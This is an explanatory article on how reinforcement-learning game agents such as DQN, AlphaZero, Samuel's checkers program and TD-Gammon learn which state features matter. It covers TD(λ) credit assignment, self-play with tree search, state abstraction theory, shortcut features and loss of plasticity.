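# How reinforcement-learning game agents discover which state features matter

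## What a state feature is and what it means for one to matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Games suit it well because the rules are explicit and the results are clear. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules and the results of games against itself.

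A chess teacher shows a beginner what to look at, such as an undefended bishop or an exposed king. These agents get no such help, so their networks have to learn through training whatever they compute about a position. Researchers have tried to find out which properties of a position the networks compute, and whether those properties hold for the game in general or only for the games the agent happened to play.

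### States, rewards and values

In one chess position, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on b2, a knight on a5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. If it is White's turn, moving the rook to e8 gives checkmate, because Black's own pawns shut the king in and neither the bishop nor the knight can capture the rook or block the check. If it is Black's turn, pushing the h-pawn gives the king a way out. The *state* therefore includes the side to move as well as the pieces. More generally, the state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what can happen next. In chess, this also includes castling rights and the number of times a position has occurred.

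An *action* here is a legal move, and White has 20 of them. The *reward* arrives only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available move. The *value function* gives the result to be expected from a state, and it depends on the policy that both players follow afterwards:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s, \pi]$$

where $z$ is the final result, $s$ the state and $\pi$ the policy. Under perfect play White's value in this position is +1. A White player who picks moves at random finds the mate one time in twenty, and has a lower value from the very same state.

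The Atari game Seaquest, in which the player shoots torpedoes at enemies, can be described the same way. The actions are joystick movements, the reward is the change in score, and the value is the total reward still to come. One still frame does not show which way a torpedo is travelling, so *Back to Basics* (2018), a study of methods for playing Atari games, includes information from earlier frames in the state. It also shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 7,056 numbers. DQN estimates a value for each action in the current state and takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the predicted value during a short stretch of Seaquest jumps when an enemy appears, peaks as the torpedo is about to hit, and drops back to about its old level once the enemy has gone.

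Chess programs had a rougher instrument long before they had learned values. An *evaluation function* is a formula that scores a position without playing it out. In Stockfish, the chess program that Silver and colleagues used as their opponent, it was a weighted sum

$$v(s, w) = \phi(s)^\top w$$

in which $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the position (material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and so on) and $w$ is the list of their weights. With the usual beginner's weights, 1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop or knight and 5 for a rook, the position above comes to 8 for White and 9 for Black. By that count Black is slightly ahead, one move before being mated. Stockfish's designers allowed for this. They trusted the raw formula only in quiet positions, and had a special search play out pending captures and checks first.

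### Given and learned features

Each entry in $\phi(s)$ is a *feature*, meaning any quantity computed from a state. "Black's material minus White's" is a feature, and so is "White can give mate in one". The number of pieces on dark squares is also a feature, though probably a useless one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) defines a human *concept* in the same way, as a function that people specify in advance. Its simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

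A feature is *given* if a person wrote it, like Stockfish's piece counts, and *learned* if a trained network computes it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) uses the term "end-to-end" for agents like DQN, which go from raw pixels to joystick actions with no hand-crafted features. Such an agent must even learn to detect the objects on the screen.

A neural network computes in *layers* of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative results with zero. Layers between the input and the output are called *hidden* layers. The nonlinear step lets a network go beyond a formula like Stockfish's, because a weighted sum cannot make one feature good only in the absence of another unless someone has already written a feature for the combination. For example, the three pawns in front of Black's king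 protect it in most positions, but in this one they trap it because the rook can reach the back rank.

A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a particular input. The AlphaZero chess network that McGrath and colleagues examined has 20 layers (strictly, blocks of layers), each with 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. Each computing step combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop's long diagonal needs several layers to cross the board. The last layer is followed by two output sections, called *heads*. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head gives a single number, the expected result. Every hidden unit is a feature in the sense above because its activation is a function of the state. Any weighted sum of activations is also a feature, so a learned feature can be spread over hundreds of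 units without showing up clearly in any of them.

The line between what an agent is given and what it learns is not entirely clean. AlphaZero's chess input is a stack of 119 board-sized grids, called planes. Most of them mark where each type of piece stands, in the current position and the seven before it, and the rest record details such as castling rights and the number of moves without progress. People chose this encoding based on the rules. Silver and colleagues also list the grid-shaped architecture, a cap on the length of games and the typical number of legal moves among the knowledge they supplied. They did not supply any judgement about which positions are good.

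### Self-play and tree search

In *self-play* the agent generates its own training data by playing both sides. AlphaZero began with random network weights, so its first games were close to random play, and it always used its latest weights to generate new games. Its chess training took 44 million games. Self-play gives the agent an equally strong opponent at every stage, but the agent's habits also determine which states it meets. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that training against only the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting, where play suits the training games but fails elsewhere. It suggests keeping older versions and drawing opponents from among them. McGrath and colleagues widened the range of games in their own AlphaZero runs by choosing the first thirty moves of each game partly at random and by adding noise to the policy's probabilities.

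*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) chooses a move by simulating lines of play. It builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for each move it has tried. Each simulation starts at the root and goes down the tree, favouring moves that have a high probability from the policy head, a high average value from earlier simulations and few visits so far. When it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds that state, and the network supplies move probabilities and a value for it. The search then uses that value to update the average for every move along the path. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, then played each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits. The policy focuses the search on fewer moves, and the value keeps the search shallow because, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains, a simulation can stop at an estimate instead of running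 to the end of the game.

Suppose an untrained network evaluates the position with the rook on e1. It gives each of White's 20 moves a probability of about 0.05 and every resulting state a value near 0. Eventually a simulation moves the rook to e8. The search has the rules built in, so it scores the checkmate as +1. That move's average value is then far higher than the others, and the search spends most of its later visits on it. The program plays the mate although its network computes nothing about mates, so good moves by the whole program are weak evidence about the features inside the network. Training does reduce the difference between the network and the whole program, since it adjusts the network towards the search's move probabilities and the final result of the game.

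### Three ways for a feature to matter

The claim that a feature matters can mean at least three things:

- The feature changes the result under perfect play. Two states that differ in it, and otherwise as little as the rules allow, have different values when neither side errs.
- The feature predicts the result in the games that the agent itself plays. Among the states that come up there, those with the feature end differently, on average, from those without it.
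- The network uses the feature to choose moves. If that quantity inside the network were different and the rest stayed the same, the move probabilities or the value would change.

An invented game shows how these can differ. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of fifteen, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The perfect strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of four. If the opponent faces 4 counters, they must leave 3, 2 or 1, and the player takes the rest. If the opponent faces 8 or 12, the player can bring the pile down to the next multiple of four whatever the opponent takes. So under perfect play, the feature "the pile is a multiple of four" determines who wins.

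How well the feature predicts results depends on who is playing. If both players play perfectly, the player to move loses from piles of 4, 8 and 12 counters. If both move at random, that player wins a third of the time from 4 counters, 46% from 8 and 49.6% from 12. An agent that starts from random play therefore gets a clear signal about the pile of 4 and almost none about the pile of 12.

Suppose training continues until the agent has settled into one line of play. The starting player takes three, which leaves 12. The other player will lose whatever it does, so no result corrects its choice, and it happens to always take one. The game runs 15, 12, 11, 8, 7, 4, 3, 0. Suppose too that the agent's input includes the last move along with the pile, much as AlphaZero's input includes earlier positions. In theory, the last move is irrelevant, because a player's prospects depend only on the size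 of the pile. But in the agent's own games, a player whose opponent has just taken three always loses, so that move perfectly predicts defeat.

Two different networks would play these games identically. One computes the remainder when the pile is divided by four. The other ignores the pile and takes one if the opponent has just taken three, and three otherwise. The agent's own games never reveal the difference, but it appears if an opponent takes two from the pile of 12. With 10 counters left, the dividing network takes two and keeps its winning position. The shortcut network takes three and leaves 7, the opponent takes three and leaves 4, the network takes one, and the opponent clears the last three. With fifteen counters, a little randomness during training would soon expose the shortcut, but in chess or Go the agent meets a tiny fraction of the possible states, so a shortcut can go undetected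 despite a great deal of randomness.

Researchers can measure how much a whole set of features contributes to winning by comparing game programs that are given features with programs that learn them. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of a single feature, and the results depend on the opponents used in the test.

*Probes* are small models that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that information about the concept is present, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues point out that the activations may only contain something correlated with the concept, and that a probe cannot distinguish the two cases. In the counter game, for example, a probe for "multiple of four" would succeed perfectly on the shortcut network when tested on positions from the agent's own games, because the answer can be inferred from the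 last move. Methods that extract features from activations without naming them in advance also don't show whether the network uses those features.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and record what the network then does. They can alter the network's activations, or they can alter the screen or the game. Altering the game can change more than one feature at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one concept cannot change without the other. Editing activations avoids this problem, but it may produce activations that no real position would, and the network's output may then mean little.

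An opponent trained against one fixed agent can find states where the agent's habits differ from the theory of the game, as the player who took two did. Solved games provide that theory as an *oracle*, which returns the correct value or move for any state. For chess, Silver and colleagues mention endgame tablebases, which are worked out backwards from finished games and give the best move in every position with up to six pieces and sometimes seven. The position with the rook on e1 has eleven pieces, too many for these tablebases, so White's win is certain only because the mate is one move away.

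## How learning from reward turns inputs into features

A network begins training with random weights, so each hidden unit at first computes an arbitrary function of the state. After each prediction, the learning rule changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and features form as these small changes add up. The rule's details therefore affect which features can form and when they stop improving.

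### Credit across time and across weights

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained networks to play backgammon with a rule called TD(λ), short for temporal difference, which Sutton had proposed in 1988. The result of a game arrives only at the end, so the rule has to divide the credit for it among all the positions that led there. Tesauro calls this temporal credit assignment. Every prediction also depends on many weights, so the rule has to divide the credit among those too, which he calls structural credit assignment. One formula does both:

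$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1}-P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w P_k$$

Here $P_t$ is the network's prediction at time $t$ (such as White's probability of winning), $w$ stands for the weights, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size.

The difference $P_{t+1}-P_t$ is the error. If White's estimated chances go from 0.50 to 0.62 after one more move, the earlier estimate was probably too low, because the later one comes from a position nearer the end. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $P_{t+1}$. The gradient $\nabla_w P_k$ assigns the structural credit by giving, for each weight, how much the prediction at time $k$ would change if that weight changed a little.

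The powers of $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, set how much temporal credit each position gets. With $\lambda = 0$, only the latest position gets any, so the rule trains each position's prediction toward the next one. With $\lambda = 1$, each position gets full credit for every later change in the prediction. If the weights stay fixed during the game, the changes after position $k$ add up to $z - P_k$, where $z$ is the final result, so this setting trains every position's prediction directly toward the result. Values in between give recent positions more credit than distant ones.

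Take one weight, on the connection from an input to a hidden unit. The input is 1, which might mean that White has a piece on a certain point of the board. The hidden unit's slope, meaning how strongly its activation responds to a small change in its weighted sum, is 0.16. The weight from the hidden unit to the output is 0.5, and the output's own slope is 0.25. The gradient is the product of these four numbers:

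$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial w} = 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.16 \times 1 = 0.02$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the weight rises by $0.1 \times (0.62 - 0.50) \times 0.02 = 0.00024$.

If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the gradient for the same weight was 0.03 one position earlier, the sum becomes $0.02 + 0.7 \times 0.03 = 0.041$, and the weight rises by $0.1 \times 0.12 \times 0.041 = 0.000492$. Slightly more than half of this increase comes from the earlier position, because its larger gradient more than offsets the reduction by $\lambda$ for being older.

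If the output weight were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the gradient would be negative and the input weight would fall. So when White's prospects turn out better than predicted, a unit that counts in White's favour comes to respond more strongly to the inputs that were present, and a unit that counts against White responds less. Which role a unit starts in depends on the random starting weights. The changes to an input's weight largely cancel if the input accompanies as many rises as falls in White's prospects, but they add up to a large weight if it regularly accompanies rises.

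The hidden unit's slope lets combinations of inputs matter. These networks commonly use S-shaped units, whose slope at activation $h$ is $h(1-h)$. The slope is 0.16 when $h$ is 0.2 or 0.8, and almost zero when the unit is fully on or off. If other inputs have switched the unit off, the input in the example gets almost no credit. Its weight therefore adapts mainly to positions where the other inputs leave the unit between on and off. In a shorter paper, also titled *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro examined the weights of two hidden units after training (with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.7$) and interpreted one as a detector of a lead in the race and the other as a detector of attacking chances.

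TD(λ) depends on the later prediction being better than the earlier one. In backgammon, a roll of the dice can change the position so much that the later prediction, $P_{t+1}$, is a poor guide to the value of the position before the roll. The agent also chooses its moves with the same predictions it is training, so the targets change as it learns. Tesauro warned that such a system might settle on predictions and moves that agree with each other but are not the best. The agent learns nothing when successive predictions agree, even if they are wrong.

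A network that predicts winning chances accurately can still play badly. In an example of Tesauro's, the true winning chances after two possible moves are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them as 0.842 and 0.843 is almost exactly right but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but picks the right move. Training on prediction error does little to make a network learn the fine distinctions between two close moves.

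### How search results enter the network

AlphaZero trains its network on the choice of move as well as on the result. Silver and colleagues give the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, as

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the final result $z$ with the value head's prediction $v$, as TD(λ) does when $\lambda = 1$. The second term is smallest when the policy head's list of move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, matches the list $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that the tree search produced for the same position. The last term penalises large weights, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $c$ is a constant.

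In the position with the mate on e8, the untrained network gives each of the 20 moves a probability of 0.05 and predicts a value of 0. Suppose 90% of the search's visits go to the mate, and White goes on to win. The value term is $(1-0)^2 = 1$, and the policy term is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. The correction to the network's raw score for each move is proportional to the search probability minus the network's own, which is +0.85 for the mate and about −0.045 for each of the others. Training passes these corrections back through the layers by the same kind of multiplication as in the worked update.

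Although the network could in principle memorise this one position, it uses the same weights for every position, and each training step averages the corrections over 4,096 positions. Some of the corrections involve Black's knight on a5, which has nothing to do with the mate. These mostly cancel out because the knight is elsewhere or missing in other back-rank mates. Corrections that involve a king shut in by its own pawns and a rook with a clear path to the last rank keep adding up, so the units come to respond to what the positions have in common.

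The improved network then generates new games. In the training runs that McGrath and colleagues describe, these go into a buffer that holds the latest million positions. The network trains on samples from the buffer, at most 30 positions per game on average, because neighbouring positions are very similar. Every 1,000 steps, the newer network takes over generating games. Because the search plays slightly better than the network alone, the new games are slightly better than those they replace.

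The game of fifteen counters shows how this cycle builds up knowledge. Suppose the search looks exactly three moves ahead and then uses the network's value estimate.

- In the first round, the search sees from piles of 5, 6 and 7 that leaving 4 wins by force. The network learns to choose that move, and learns that a player facing 4 counters loses.
- In the second round, the search starts from 9, 10 or 11 and can reach a pile of 4 with the opponent to move. An untrained network would have given that pile a meaningless value, but this one scores it as lost for the opponent, so the search recommends leaving 8.
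- In the third round, the same thing happens four counters further from the end, and the search recommends leaving 12.

The search is no deeper in the third round than in the first. A network that memorized 4, 8 and 12 separately would fit these training examples as well as one that computes remainders, but only the second would correctly evaluate a position with forty counters. Memorization may well be more likely, since computing remainders resembles computing parity (whether a number is odd or even), which is hard to learn with gradient-based methods.

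A similar build-up seems to happen in chess. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the output of AlphaZero's value head from human concepts at different stages of training. Early on, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. A plausible explanation is that an extra queen helps even a weak player, while an exposed king does little harm until the opponent has learned to attack it.

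### What a feature may leave out

A network with far fewer weights than there are positions has to treat many positions alike. The theory of *state abstraction* describes which differences an agent can safely ignore. An abstraction is a function $\phi$ that gives each state a label, and the agent treats all states with the same label as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier versions of the idea into one scheme. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.)

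One of their definitions uses the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total reward to be expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly afterwards. Two states may share a label only if these values agree:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

In the counter game, if both sides play perfectly, taking one counter from a pile of 5 wins and taking two or three loses. The same is true for piles of 9 and 13, so all three can share a label. The thirteen piles from 3 to 15 reduce to four labels, one for each remainder after division by four. This excludes piles of 1 and 2, where some moves are illegal. The state can also omit the opponent's last move.

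*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) sets out a stricter rule, which merges states only if each action brings the same reward and the same chance of moving to each merged group. The agent can still ignore the last move under this rule, but it cannot merge any of the piles. A player can win at once with 3 counters but not with 7, so these piles need different labels. Piles of 4 and 8 then need different labels too, because taking one counter leaves 3 and 7, and the same reasoning applies to larger piles.

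Walsh, Li and Littman list five rules and what each guarantees in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. *Planning* here means computing a policy from a known model of the task. *Q-learning* means learning action values from experience, as DQN does.

| What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
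| Optimal action values | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | Values may not settle, but the policy is optimal |
| The best action only | Policy can be worse | Policy can be worse |

Keeping the best action is not enough. With 4 counters every move loses, so taking one is as good as any other move, and with 5 counters taking one wins. The loosest rule lets these two piles share a label because taking one is a best move in both. A player with 6 counters then cannot tell leaving 4, which wins, from leaving 5, which loses.

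Walsh and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid world. The agent's state includes its two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One useless action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Preserving all the optimal action values requires the colour and both coordinates, while preserving only the best action and its value requires just the coordinates. The horizontal coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but planning with only that coordinate gives a worse policy.

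These results describe what information an agent can safely discard, but a trained network may keep much of it. Apart from the penalty on large weights, nothing in AlphaZero's loss removes useless information. Applying the theory is also circular, because it requires $Q^*$, which the agent does not yet know. Jong and Stone, who proposed ignoring features irrelevant to the optimal policy, remarked that discovering structure is harder than learning policies. They therefore suggested finding abstractions in easy tasks and transferring them to hard ones.

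### Models that are wrong where it does no harm

Some agents have to learn the rules as well. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model that predicts the consequences of moves. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model needs to be. Their answer uses the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead:

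$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,]$$

The Bellman update takes the reward $r$ for an action $a$ chosen by policy $\pi$ and adds the value $v$ of the next state $s'$, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and set of functions $v$, if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

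Suppose a model of the counter game predicts that taking one counter from a pile of 9 leaves 4 instead of 8. The player to move loses from either pile under perfect play, so the mistake doesn't change the predicted value. If the agent also had to predict how many moves remain, the mistake would make that prediction wrong.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, until nothing but the true model is left. For a game with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave the model's transition probabilities at most

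$$|\mathcal{S}|\,(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk)$$

dimensions in which to vary. With 16 states, 3 actions and policies that cover all three actions, each new function lowers the bound by 48, and it reaches zero at 16 functions. An agent that has to predict many different things must therefore represent more of the game than one that predicts only who will win.

Grimm and colleagues also tested the idea with models too small to capture everything. In "catch" and a navigation task with four rooms, they compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The value-equivalent models led to better policies throughout, and their advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted. Both tasks are small. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that MuZero may perform well because it trains on many policies and functions. They leave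 open whether a value-equivalent model also leads to a matching set of state features.

### Which features win when several would do

Training corrects the network only on positions that occur. In the worked update, an input of 0 makes the gradient 0, so its weight does not change. Self-play limits which positions occur, but Tesauro notes an advantage of this in his shorter paper. His networks trained on expert moves sometimes imitated their way into complicated positions they could not evaluate, whereas a self-taught player at least learns to handle the positions its own strategy produces.

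The settings of a training run also affect the mix of positions. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero played 20% of games to the end, and in the other 80% it resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less. Resigning saves time on games that are already decided, but leaves fewer examples of how to finish them.

The architecture makes some features easier to learn than others. AlphaZero's convolutional layers apply the same weights at every point of the board, so a pattern learned in one place carries over to the rest. Silver and colleagues explain that this suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and depend on neighbouring points, but suits chess less well, because pawns have a special first move and a queen can cross the whole board. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each Go position. AlphaZero does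 not do this, so it has to learn from its games that a Go position and its mirror image are equally good.

A network's architecture and input coding can affect its learning more than closeness to the reward does. Tesauro expected the last phase of a backgammon game to be the easiest to learn because it is closest to the result. But his networks played the early phases well and the late ones worse, and he concluded that the way he had encoded the board and built the network mattered more. A suitable architecture still needs training. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites an experiment on four Atari games in which encoders (the early layers that process the screen) did much worse with fixed random weights than with trained ones.

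Sometimes two features predict reward equally well in every game the agent plays. Suppose a relevant input and an irrelevant one are always present together, the true value is 1, and the network predicts it by adding the weights of the inputs that are present. Both weights receive the same gradient, so if they start at zero, they both end at 0.5. The prediction is then perfect and learning stops. If the irrelevant input later goes missing, the prediction falls to 0.5, though the true value is still 1.

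When one feature is directly available and the other takes several layers to compute, the network is likely to rely on the available one. This is how the counter-game network could learn to respond to the opponent's last move instead of the pile. A real case is the platform game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the far right kept running right when the coin was elsewhere. In chess, McGrath and colleagues say that the current position alone captures the full state, yet giving AlphaZero a few earlier positions slightly improved its performance. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the history helps by pointing to the part of the board where something has just happened or merely because it correlates with results in self-play.

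### Units that stop learning

Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If a unit's sum is negative for every input, its slope is zero, so the gradients for its incoming weights are zero. The gradients for its outgoing weights are also zero because they are proportional to its activation. Training on the prediction error alone therefore cannot reactivate the unit. *SingularClip* (2026) calls units *dormant* if they are active for almost no inputs.

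According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Sokar and colleagues showed in 2023 that dormant units build up in reinforcement-learning agents during training, and that resetting these units helps the agent keep learning. Dormancy is part of a wider problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn from new data. Plasticity matters more in self-play than in most kinds of training, because the games keep changing. A chess network forms its first features from nearly random games and must later form new ones suited to strong play. *AltNet* (2025) discusses the related problem of primacy bias, in which agents overfit to their early experience and then learn less from later experience.

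A network can lose plasticity without any dead units. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by ten. *SingularClip* describes how weights tend to grow during training, so that each step changes the network less until learning stalls. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the feature learning seen early in training. However, a high learning rate can make units die.

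Researchers disagree about how well the causes of plasticity loss are understood. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms from theory, while *AltNet* calls the precise cause unknown. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) likewise write that the causal mechanisms have not been clearly identified. They found that the amount of random variation in an agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. If this also holds for game agents, exploration would affect their features both through the positions they encounter and through their ability to learn from those positions.

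Plasticity loss is also hard to measure. *AltNet* uses the agent's performance as a stand-in for plasticity, but performance can drop for other reasons. Counting dormant units is more direct, but it may miss part of the damage. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) proposed a different marker, the stagnant neuron, and tested repair methods on teams of agents playing StarCraft battles. The same methods worked better when they targeted stagnant neurons rather than dormant ones.

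Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks and added controlled amounts of noise to their observations and actions. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. Noise could speed up this loss in the harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier settings. Methods that protect plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks. In the most difficult noisy settings, though, agents failed mainly because of instability in temporal-difference learning itself, where the network trains on its own changing predictions.

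## Given features and learned features compared in checkers, backgammon and Go

The features a program learns may not be good ones. One way to judge them is to train some programs with given features, which people wrote, and others with only the board position, then compare how well they play. A given feature is a function of the state, so it usually adds no information and only spares the network from computing it. How much that helps depends on the game, the size of the network and the length of training.

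### Samuel's fixed list of terms

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a checkers program that ran on an IBM 704 computer and learned by playing. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum, much as Stockfish later did. Samuel supplied the terms from what he called a "redundant and incomplete list", and the program had to work out their signs and weights.

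Samuel's list had 38 terms, with 16 in use at any time and 22 in reserve. Twenty-seven were simple comparisons of the two sides, for example of their mobility. The other 11 each combined two simple terms and could, for example, count only when both comparisons favoured the program. Combining every pair in all four possible ways would have produced 1,404 terms, so Samuel used only a few combinations at a time.

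After each move, the program compared its score for the previous position with a new score obtained by searching ahead. If the new score was higher, the terms that had favoured the program should have had more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term's contribution and the sign of the change in score, and gave the largest weights to the terms with the highest correlations. After every move, the active term with the lowest correlation received a mark. A term with eight marks moved to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front replaced it. A discarded term returned to use after about 176 moves.

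In self-play, the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula as it played, while Beta kept one formula for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them did so again later with the opposite sign. Samuel thought new terms were gaining large weights on too little evidence. Among other changes, he had the program replace a term every 32 moves instead of every 8, and learning became much steadier. Alpha won 16 and lost 12 of the first 28 games, then won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of the next 28. Samuel warned that these figures were not strictly comparable, partly because Beta now adopted Alpha's formula less often.

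The program could not replace or reweight one further term, the difference in pieces. It learned by making its scores agree with later scores, but a useless term could achieve perfect agreement if it never changed, as in Samuel's example of a count of the squares on the board. Fixing the piece term by hand ruled out such solutions and made the program play for an advantage in pieces. With the term's sign reversed, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

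This procedure selects features but does not create any. Samuel considered the objection that a program should generate its own terms, and replied that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do it. The program could therefore use only the terms he had managed to define, and he had failed to define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. He had found other terms almost by accident, including a measure of how widely the pieces spread around one diagonal of the board. His attempts to score positions without the usual checkers concepts had all failed. In the sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which look up a score for a combination of terms. He thought the new method much superior, but it still relied on terms that people had written.

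### Backgammon from the bare board

In backgammon, two players roll two dice to race 15 checkers each along 24 points in opposite directions. A lone checker on a point is a *blot*. If an opposing checker lands there, the blot goes to the *bar* in the middle of the board and must start again from the far end. Two or more checkers on a point keep the opponent off it.

Tesauro gave his backgammon networks only the number of checkers on each point, on the bar and off the board, along with whose turn it was. Some networks had no hidden units, and the others had one hidden layer of 10 to 40 units. They learned with TD(λ) by playing against themselves. Tesauro tested them against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program. He estimated that human beginners win about 40% of their games against it, intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. His networks won about 1% before training.

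For comparison, he trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions labeled with the moves human experts preferred. The best of these won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool, while the best self-taught network won 66.2%. In 10,000 games between the two, the self-taught network won 55%. Over that many games, the difference is unlikely to be due to luck, but the two networks had trained on very different amounts of data. The largest self-taught network trained on 200,000 games, or at least 10 million positions at 50 to 60 moves per game.

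The best self-taught network also won half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games, and its inputs included hand-written features as well as the raw board. Self-play had therefore made up for the lack of expert games and hand-written features.

The Gammontool scores don't measure how well the network played the racing phase. In a passage that Pollack and Blair later quoted, Tesauro explained that once the two sides had passed each other and could no longer hit, Gammontool's own routine finished the game for both. He added that this spared the network a penalty for having learned that phase rather poorly.

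*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the order in which backgammon networks learned. In the first few thousand games, they learned to hit, avoid blots and build new points. A weighted sum of the raw inputs can express all of these by counting blots as bad and held points as good. These ideas alone made the networks play better than a typical human beginner. The networks learned ideas that depend on context after tens of thousands of games. For example, the 7 point is valuable early on, when it blocks the opponent and gives a player's other checkers somewhere to land, but it is a liability once those checkers have all come home. Only a network with hidden units can make this distinction.

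### Reading two hidden units by eye

The racing and attacking detectors that Tesauro described were two hidden units in his best network, and he diagrammed the weights connecting them to the board. The racing unit has negative weights for Black's checkers that grow steadily along the board, as if the unit were adding up how far those checkers still had to travel. It also has positive weights for checkers that Black has taken off and negative weights for those that White has.

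The attacking unit has strong positive weights for White checkers on the bar and for points that Black holds in his home board (the last six points of his journey). It has positive weights for White's blots and negative weights for points that White holds in Black's home board. These weights favour a Black attack, because a White checker on the bar has to re-enter through Black's home board and cannot land on the points Black holds. Tesauro concluded that the network had apparently solved the problem of discovering features. He quoted Frey, who wrote in 1986 that Samuel had been disappointed not to find a mechanical way of defining features, and that nobody had found a practical one since.

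Drawings like these are informative because each weight belongs to a particular place on the board, so a backgammon player can see which checkers raise a unit's activation and which lower it. But they have limits:

- A single unit in this network is a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve. A lead in the race is also a weighted sum of the checkers, so a network with no hidden units could represent it equally well. The changing value of the 7 point is likely to depend on several units together, and would then not appear in a drawing of any one of them.
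- The drawings don't reveal how much the output depends on either unit. Tesauro did not report switching one off to see whether the network played differently.
- He showed two units out of 40 and wrote that *some* of the structure made sense to a knowledgeable player. In 1995 he described the patterns as "roughly corresponding" to useful features. Someone who looks through 40 diagrams for familiar ideas will probably find a few.

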